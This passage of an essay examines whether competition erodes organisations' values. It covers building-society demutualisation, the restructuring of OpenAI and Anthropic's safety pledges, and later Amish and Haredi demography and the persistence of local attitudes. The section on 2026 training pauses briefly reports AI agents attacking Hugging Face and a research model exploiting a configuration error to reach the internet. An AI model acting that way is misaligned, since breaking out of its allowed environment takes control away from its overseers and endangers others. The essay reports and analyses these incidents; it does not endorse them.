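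Later events support Stephens. The converts had all been large, successful mutuals, and none survives as an independent company. Economics Help lists Abbey National and Alliance & Leicester as parts of the Spanish bank Santander, while the Bank of Ireland took over Bristol & West. Northern Rock, which had grown quickly on money borrowed from financial markets, suffered a run in 2007, and the government nationalised it the next year. Virgin Money later took over part of its business, and in 2024 Nationwide, the largest remaining building society, bought Virgin Money. Yorkshire, Coventry, Skipton and Leeds are also still mutual. Mutuals could fail too, as the Dunfermline society did in 2009. But if competition had been weeding out mutuals, we would expect the converts to have done better.

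Building societies stopped converting into companies partly because most of those left were too small to manage alone if they converted. From 1997, many also began requiring new members to give any windfall from a future conversion to charity, so people had nothing to gain by joining just for the payout. This rule worked even if other lenders ignored it, because the danger came from a society's own members. It is harder to protect a commitment this way when rivals can exploit it.

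### OpenAI's need for capital

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit laboratory that hoped to develop AI for everyone's benefit, free from the need to make money. In its 2018 charter, it promised that if a careful project that shared its values came close to building AGI first, it would stop competing with that project and start helping it. A year later it set up a profit-making arm that capped investors' returns, because it expected to need billions of dollars for computing.

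In late 2024, OpenAI proposed to free the business from the nonprofit's control. It dropped the plan in 2025 after public opposition, as Aktuálně.cz reported in *Jazykový model ChatGPT postihly výpadky*. That October, the business became a public benefit corporation, which must consider a stated public purpose as well as profit. The nonprofit kept control and about a quarter of the shares, and the company removed the cap on returns.

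Competition explains much of OpenAI's move away from being a charity. To keep up with Google, it had to raise comparable sums, and investors who supply that much money want a return. It could still have remained a charity if it had been content to do safety research on smaller models. The nonprofit's formal control also proved hard to use. When its board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023, nearly all the staff threatened to leave. He returned within five days, and most of the directors who had dismissed him lost their seats.

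In April 2025, OpenAI also announced that it might adjust its safety requirements if another leading developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. According to Liberal.gr's *Η OpenAI θα αλλάξει τους μηχανισμούς ασφαλείας* (2025), OpenAI would first confirm that the risks had really changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, judge that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its own safeguards stronger than the rival's. The last condition limits how far OpenAI could relax its safeguards in response to a rival, but OpenAI itself decides whether it has met that condition.

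### The promise Anthropic dropped

Former OpenAI staff founded Anthropic in 2021, with safety as a main purpose. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in September 2023, tied each level of AI capability to a set of safeguards. If the safeguards were not ready in time, the company would have to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models", as quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*. On 24 February 2026, Anthropic replaced the policy with one without this promise.

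The old policy had some success. In the post that announced the change, Anthropic (2026) credits it with pushing the company to build better filters against requests for help with chemical and biological weapons. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar policies within months. But Anthropic had met these early requirements at a reasonable cost, and it gave three reasons for expecting the later ones to be different:

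- Its tests could not settle whether a model had crossed a danger threshold. Models passed the quick tests of biological knowledge, and longer studies took so long that more powerful models were available before they ended.
- Governments had moved slowly on safety and now cared more about growth and competitiveness.
- A single company might be unable to provide the strongest safeguards. Anthropic cites a RAND report which judged that the highest standard of security against theft by hostile states was not currently possible.

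Anthropic also argues in the policy that if careful developers paused and others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace" (quoted in Shapero, 2026, *Anthropic narrows AI safety policy pledge*). According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, an Anthropic executive speaking to TIME questioned whether unilateral commitments made sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

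The new policy separates what Anthropic plans to do whatever other companies do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It sets public goals that Anthropic will grade itself on but does not consider binding. It also requires a risk report every three to six months.

Competition seems the best explanation of why Anthropic dropped this particular promise, though some of the change looks like learning. The company found that its thresholds were vague and that one of its standards was out of reach, but those discoveries could equally have led to a stricter policy. Anthropic says that when it was unsure whether a model had crossed a threshold, it put the safeguards in place anyway, and it could have treated later thresholds the same way. If the necessary safeguards were impossible, the old policy called for a pause. Judging by Anthropic's stated reasons, pausing looks like a mistake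 mainly because the company has rivals.

As with the polio foundation, whether Anthropic's values drifted depends on how we describe its goal. If the goal was to lower the risk from AI across the industry, the company changed only its means, but if the goal included never training a model it could not make safe, the company gave up part of that goal. A promise to stop matters most when stopping is hard, and Anthropic withdrew its promise before circumstances required it to stop.

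### Pauses without a promise

Both companies nevertheless held back later in 2026. After its agents attacked the AI platform Hugging Face in July, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for two weeks on models it meant to release. It kept its largest planned run on hold for longer. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that the tighter security caused significant costs and delays, and that monitoring increased the computing needed to run the monitored models by about 20%.

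In September an OpenAI research model used a configuration error to reach the internet, and the company again paused training of its most capable models. The pause lasted 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. During that time, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of its research systems, and it fixed the flaws they found before training resumed on 1 October. Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?* notes that OpenAI later acknowledged the pause had hurt its competitive position.

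Incidents explain these decisions better than a change of values or leaders does. The decisions show that a company in a close race can stop for a while when its own systems alarm it. They are weaker evidence on whether it would stop for a danger that was not yet visible, or for a year instead of 11 days.

On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve its security and alignment. Amodei writes, in a passage reproduced in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), that no incident prompted the delay and that leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic's lead were three months, a six-week delay would use up half of it. The company also began a trial in which it waits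 14 days before using a new frontier model to help improve later ones.

Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* gives reasons for doubt. Nobody outside Anthropic saw the original schedule or can check the new one. The company had already told investors about a delay of more than a month before its shares began trading on 19 November, and it released new models on 9 November. Its shares rose on the day of the announcement, though index funds had to buy them that day. The blogger does believe Anthropic moved something on its schedule, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk.

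Amodei thinks competition can sometimes reward restraint. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), he describes asking new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's responsible practices attracted them. He says those companies then become much more interested in the practice. This resembles the models in which visible preferences help cooperators, since recruits can choose a company for its restraint only if that restraint is visible. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi likes the mechanism but objects that Anthropic also encourages others to race towards superintelligence, and that the safety standard it sets is still far too low.

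### Rules for every competitor

In July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement that each company and country faces intense pressure not to slow down alone. They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop ways of slowing all frontier AI development. On 12 September, Amodei called for a slower pace, and *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the four biggest laboratories endorsed the idea within nine hours.

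The agreement on safety between rival AI companies did not produce a binding rule. *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (Huamani and Chan, 2026) lists competition at home and abroad, the pursuit of profit and President Trump's opposition among the obstacles. The companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House on 29 September. By early December, there were still no new laws and no real enforcement, according to *AI leaders beg* (2026), an Axios article republished by Ya Libnan.

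Amodei now wants Congress to require risk assessments, independent audits and evaluators who work inside the companies. He also proposes that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to help develop the next one, and that the government be able to block training or releases. He rejects a complete halt, partly because he fears that authoritarian states would build powerful AI first. OpenAI's leaders proposed limits on how far AI may exceed human intelligence, with the limits rising as companies proved that their safeguards worked.

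A law, unlike a promise, would apply to rivals that never agreed to it. It could also make coordination legally safer for the companies, since a slowdown that rivals arranged among themselves might count as an illegal cartel. UA.News' *OpenAI 和 Anthropic 提议放缓人工智能的发展* reports that OpenAI asked members of Congress whether such an agreement would be lawful.

But the same rule can cost some companies more than others. David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's science and technology council, calls Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", because large laboratories can absorb fixed costs that small companies can't. A $10 million audit is trivial for a company with $50 billion in revenue but ruinous for one with $20 million. Amodei would apply the rules only to companies at or near the frontier, which answers part of this objection, though someone would have to decide where the frontier begins. A critic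 quoted in Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) objects that the plan also doesn't cover how to keep the regulator honest.

An American law would still resemble Hauser's partial vote, because it would not bind developers in China. Binding every developer in the world would require something like Bostrom's singleton, at least for this technology. But the comparison with the pool is too pessimistic in one way, because a single heavy user could empty the pool at once, while a developer who is behind needs time to catch up.

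Suppose American companies are eight months ahead, and a law slows them to two thirds of their usual pace. Rivals who continue at full speed gain four months a year and catch up after two years. A single company with a two-month lead that slowed by the same amount would lose its lead in six months. The real figures are uncertain, and followers who learn from the leaders' models might slow down too. Amodei would try to extend this time by keeping restrictions on chip exports to China while seeking a safety agreement with it.

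## How strongly selection acts on the values of whole populations

When cultures compete by how many children their members raise, each round of selection takes a generation, whereas a company that slows down can lose its lead within months. Hanson expects small religious groups with large families to take over from a shrinking liberal world. Whether they do depends on how many children they have, how many of those children stay, and how quickly everyone else's values change in the meantime.

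### The Amish and the Haredim today

According to Elizabethtown College's *Amish Population Profile 2026*, 421,200 Amish lived in North America in June 2026, counting only groups that travel by horse and buggy. Families have five or more children on average, at least 85% of those children join the church as young adults, and hardly anyone joins from outside.

The profile gives a doubling time of about 20 years, but growth since 2017 implies about 22 years, and the past year's growth of 2.5% implies 28. One year's estimate is too rough to show that Amish population growth is slowing. At the rate of the past nine years, the Amish would equal the roughly 380 million other people in the United States and Canada in about 220 years, if that number stayed constant. At last year's rate, it would take about 275 years.

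Cahaner and Malach (2025), in *Annual Statistical Report on Ultra-Orthodox (Haredi) Society in Israel 2025*, count 1.45 million Haredim, or 14.3% of Israel's population, up from 10% in 2009. The Haredi population grows by about 4.2% a year, which doubles it in 17 years. Haredi women now have 6.5 children on average, down from 7.5 twenty years ago. Other Jewish women in Israel have 2.2.

Retention is harder to measure. About 13% of people who grew up Haredi and were born between 1957 and 1961 no longer call themselves Haredi, according to The Times of Israel's *Not an issue of faith, but rather of lifestyle*. Earlier generations left at higher rates, and leaving became harder from the 1970s, when the community closed itself off. The Israel Democracy Institute finds that leaving has become more common again among younger people. Among those born between 1993 and 1997, people left at ten times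 the rate that others joined, and the institute estimates that about 3,000 young people leave each year. But the Haredi population now grows by about 60,000 a year, so even if the number leaving doubled to 6,000, it would equal only a tenth of that growth.

A Pew Research Center survey found that fewer than 1% of all Israeli Jews grew up Haredi and then left. The share of people raised Haredi who left could be much higher, because they are a minority of Israeli Jews. If they were a tenth of Israeli Jews, a loss equal to 1% of all Israeli Jews would mean that one in ten people raised Haredi had left, which is close to the figure for the older generation.

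Official forecasts put the Haredim at 16% of Israel's population in 2030 and at two million people in 2033. Tercatin's *By 2050, almost one in four Israelis will be ultra-Orthodox, study indicates* reports that they could be almost a quarter of the population by 2050. An older official projection put them at about half of Israel's Jews by 2059, but the Taub Center's *Are Israeli Jews Becoming More Secular?* (2018) warned that the projection did not seem to account fully for some demographic changes.

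One of those changes may be in family size. The Taub Center's *Israel 2025* (2025) uses the number of children Haredi women are having in their twenties to project that their completed families will shrink to 4.3 children. Any projection that holds fertility at today's level would then be too high. The decline would slow growth considerably but wouldn't end it. If 13% of children leave, each generation is about 2.8 times as large as the last with 6.5 children per woman, and about 1.9 times as large with 4.3. With 4.3 children per woman, growth would stop only if more than half of each generation left.

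### How long a takeover would take

Suppose a group makes up 1% of a population and doubles every 25-year generation, while the rest stays the same size. The group has to grow 99-fold to equal the rest.

| Share of each generation that leaves | Growth per generation | Years until the group equals the rest |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.0 times | 165 |
| One fifth | 1.6 times | 245 |
| One third | 1.33 times | 400 |
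| One half | none | never |

These figures assume that people who leave don't add to the rest of the population. If they do, and have just enough children to replace themselves, the group that loses a fifth of each generation needs about 300 years instead of 245.

Smaller families could stop the takeover even if nobody left. Suppose the group doubles in the first generation and its growth factor then falls by 0.1 each generation, to 1.9, then 1.8, and so on. The group peaks at about 40% of the population after 250 years and then starts to shrink. Haredi fertility has been falling much faster than this. It fell by one child per woman in less than a generation, which, with 13% leaving, lowers the growth factor by more than 0.4.

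Growth can also undermine the conditions that made it possible. Only 54% of Haredi men have jobs, and Cahaner and Malach attribute a recent rise in the number of men in full-time religious study partly to state support. Haredi households pay about a third as much in income tax, social security and health insurance as other households. If half of all Israeli households paid at that rate, the average household would pay a third less than non-Haredi households pay now. The government might then have to cut the support that helps large families get by. The Amish depend much less on the state, but they need affordable farmland or other work, and they already start new settlements partly to find them.

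Projections also count people by group label, and a group's values may change while its label stays the same. The share of Haredi girls who take at least one of Israel's school-leaving exams rose from 31% in 2008–09 to 77% in 2022–23, while the share of boys stayed at 16%. Regular internet use among Haredi adults rose from 28% in 2008 to 69%. A Haredi majority in 2100 might hold quite different values from today's Haredim.

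### Does inherited fertility guarantee a rebound?

The Amish and the Haredim are unusually separate from their neighbours. Some researchers think selection will raise fertility even in populations without such groups, because people from large families tend to have more children.

Collins and Page (2018), in *The heritability of fertility makes world population stabilization unlikely*, built this into the United Nations' population model. Large families contribute more than their share of the next generation. If half of all mothers have one child and half have three, the average mother has two children, but three quarters of the children come from families of three, so the average child grows up in a family of 2.5. Let f be the average number of children per woman and θ the average family size as children experience it. The change in fertility over a generation is then

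Δf = h² × (θ − f)

Here h² is heritability, the proportion of the variation in fertility due to genetic differences. Studies of twins and families in modern populations mostly put it between 0.2 and 0.4, and Collins and Page use 0.3.

Collins and Page also assume that family sizes follow a Poisson distribution, the pattern produced by random, independent events. θ is then always f + 1, so fertility rises by 0.3 children per generation whatever its level. Europe had about 1.6 children per woman in the early 2010s. At that rate, with 30-year generations, it would reach about 2.45 after 85 years. The full model gives 2.46 for the end of the century, compared with 1.83 from the United Nations' method. For the world as a whole, Collins and Page project 12.4 billion people in 2100 instead of 11.3 billion, with less than a 5% chance that the population stabilises this century.

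In a demographic research note, Arenberg and others (2022) dispute the conclusion. They accept that fertility runs in families but deny that this is enough for long-run growth. In one example, high-fertility women have an average of 1.2 daughters each and low-fertility women have 0.33. Four fifths of the daughters in the first group and three quarters in the second have the same fertility as their mothers. A survey of this population would find that women from large families had more children, just as real surveys do. Yet the population shrinks by about 1.3% per generation, because too many daughters of high-fertility mothers choose small families.

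The note also gives reasons to doubt that high-fertility groups will stay above replacement. Fertility has fallen in all but two of 48 mostly developing countries with good survey data, and in each of 16 groups of Indian women divided by region, religion, schooling and whether they live in a city. Religious Americans have more children than other Americans, but completed family size fell by about 20% in both groups between women born in the 1940s and those born in the 1970s.

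The two models differ in what happens to people who don't take after their parents. In Collins and Page's model, their fertility moves toward their society's average, which keeps rising, so imperfect inheritance slows the increase but can't stop it. In the research note's model, they adopt a way of life that has its own low birth rate, so the transmission term in the Price equation can completely cancel the selection term while fertility is still below replacement.

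Collins and Page assume that no new lifestyles or other changes will lower fertility, but they acknowledge that such changes are plausible, for example a virtual reality so attractive that it changes how people relate to each other. Their best reply is that selection has already favoured people who want children despite contraception, careers and low child mortality. To keep fertility down, a new change would have to affect people whom those changes did not.

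So far the evidence favours the note, at least over decades. The United Nations' 2024 projections put the world's population in 2100 at about 10.2 billion, below the 11.3 billion that Collins and Page thought was too low. That doesn't rule out a later rebound. The note's condition for growth is that high-fertility women have, on average, more than one daughter who keeps their way of life. Amish women, with five children each and 85% retention, average about 2.1 such daughters. Even one small group would eventually make the whole population grow if it stayed above the threshold for centuries.

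### Six centuries of local hatred

Births can change a population's values only if children keep their parents' values for long enough. Some historical evidence suggests that values can last a very long time, even when they seem to bring no benefit.

When the Black Death reached Germany in 1348, people in many towns blamed the Jews and murdered them. Voigtlaender and Voth (2011), in *Persecution Perpetuated*, found such killings in 218 of the 299 towns where Jews had certainly lived and the record is clear. In the 1920s, attacks on Jews were six times as likely in towns with a medieval massacre. The Nazi Party's share of the vote in 1928, when it still campaigned heavily on antisemitism, was 1.5 times as high there as elsewhere.

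Jews were largely absent from Germany for about three hundred years after the fifteenth century. During that time, most people could hardly have learned to hate Jews from contact with them, or profited from that hatred. Few people married outside their town or moved away, which probably helped local attitudes survive.

About 23 generations separate the Black Death from the 1920s. A town that lost a tenth of its difference in attitudes from other towns in each generation would have 9% of it left by the end, and a town that lost a twentieth would have 31%. For the difference to remain visible, parents and neighbours must have passed on these attitudes more faithfully than most of the groups in the turnover model pass on theirs.

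However, the difference between towns persisted while the overall level of antisemitism changed. Antisemitic parties had become almost insignificant in Germany by 1914, and antisemitism surged after the defeat of 1918. Attacks were rare in the 1920s. Voigtlaender and Voth found only 37 places with a major one, so more than four fifths of the towns with a medieval massacre had no major attack in that decade.

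The difference disappeared in towns that had belonged to the Hanseatic League, a network of long-distance traders who stood to lose money by being hostile to outsiders. It also disappeared in towns that grew quickly, where newcomers seem to have diluted the attitudes the town passed on, as in the turnover model.

The economists Paola Giuliano and Nathan Nunn proposed a more general explanation in 2021. Customs that worked for people's grandparents will probably work for them too if conditions have stayed much the same, but people have less reason to follow those customs if conditions keep changing. They used reconstructed temperatures from the years 500 to 1900 to measure how much the climate varied between generations where people's ancestors lived. People whose ancestors lived with more variation say tradition matters less to them, and their customs, such as those about women's work and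 cousin marriage, have changed more. Among immigrants to the United States, those with ancestors from such places are also less likely to marry within their own group.

If this explanation is right, the weakening of tradition in a fast-changing world is partly a sensible response that humans have made before, not simply a failure of selection.

### Could the persistence be an illusion?

Neighbouring places resemble each other in climate, wealth, religion and much else. The economist Morgan Kelly argued in 2019 that this makes many studies of persistence look far more conclusive than they are. If two unrelated things both vary smoothly across a map, they will often correlate by chance.

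Suppose a researcher has data on 1,400 towns in 40 regions, and all the towns within a region are alike. She then has only 40 independent observations. If she treats the towns as independent, her result will look almost six times as strong as it is, and what seems like overwhelming evidence may be no stronger than chance would produce.

Kelly examined 27 persistence studies from leading journals. In most of them, he could explain the modern outcome better with artificial data that varied smoothly across the map than with the real historical variable. Often the historical variable also "explained" modern outcomes that he had made up.

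Defenders of these studies reply that the problem is much smaller when researchers compare places close together or control for differences between regions. They also point out that the result of Kelly's test depends on how smoothly the artificial data vary. Neither reply resolves the problem for every study, and comparisons between whole countries remain the most vulnerable because there are few countries and neighbouring countries are often alike.

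Voigtlaender and Voth's study is more convincing than most. They compared towns only a few kilometres apart, some with a massacre and some without, so broad regional differences can't easily explain their result. They also found the pattern in several other measures, including deportations and letters to an antisemitic newspaper. The study is good evidence that a local attitude can last for centuries among people who rarely move. It doesn't show that values usually last that long, and few people today live in towns so cut off from outsiders.

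### Values on the move

Surveys show that values can change within a few decades. Joshua Jackson and Danila Medvedev (2024) analysed answers from more than 400,000 people in 76 countries between 1981 and 2022. They found that values had diverged between countries, especially on tolerance and self-expression, where rich Western countries changed differently from most of the world. Neighbouring countries grew more alike.

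This counts against the idea that the whole world is adopting one set of values, though Hanson's claim is mainly about elites, and these surveys cover ordinary people. The changes also happened within about 40 years, less than two generations, so differences in birth rates could hardly have produced them.

Vogl and Freese (2020), in *Differential fertility makes society more conservative on family values*, compared the two forces directly, using American surveys of about 12,000 adults between 2004 and 2018. People with more brothers and sisters were more likely to oppose abortion and same-sex marriage, mainly because large families tend to be more religious and less educated. Vogl and Freese then calculated what opinion would have been if every family had counted equally, regardless of how many children it had.

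Differences in family size had raised opposition to same-sex marriage by 3.0 percentage points and opposition to abortion by 3.6. Over the same fourteen years, opposition to same-sex marriage fell from 58% to 25%, by about as much among people from large families as among those from small ones. If we treat the effect of family size as 3 to 4 points per generation, opinion on same-sex marriage became more liberal roughly 15 to 20 times as fast as differences in family size were making it more conservative.

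Fertility matters more when people's opinions are stable. Opposition to abortion hardly changed in these years, so the 3.6 points were a lasting addition to the conservative side. In *Demography leads to more conservative European societies*, Fieder and Huber argue that fertility is having a similar effect in Europe.

Schooling may be one way that children come to differ from their parents. Opposition to same-sex marriage was 31 points lower among Americans with a graduate degree than among those who had not finished high school, and opposition to abortion was 40 points lower. Schools may not have caused these gaps, since people with liberal views may also be more likely to stay in education. In Israel, Taub Center researchers followed pupils over several years and found that 11% of girls and 13% of boys left Haredi schools. More of them moved to state religious schools than to secular ones,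 so many may have become less strict without giving up religion. The researchers concluded that these transfers were slowing Haredi growth only slightly.

Conversion therefore changes opinion much faster than births do in the United States as a whole, at least on questions where opinion is moving. If that movement stopped and births kept adding 3 to 4 points per generation, undoing the change of those fourteen years would take roughly 200 to 275 years. Another shift like the last one could cancel two centuries of those gains in little more than a decade.

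Births among the Haredim already more than offset the number of people who leave. The Haredi share of Israel's population has risen by more than four percentage points since 2009, and on current projections Haredim could make up about half of the country's Jews within two generations. The Amish also grow much faster than they lose members, but they start from about 0.1% of the US population and would need two centuries or more to equal the rest of it in number. Throughout that time, they would have to keep having large families and keep most of their children in the community, which no modern population has yet done for so long.
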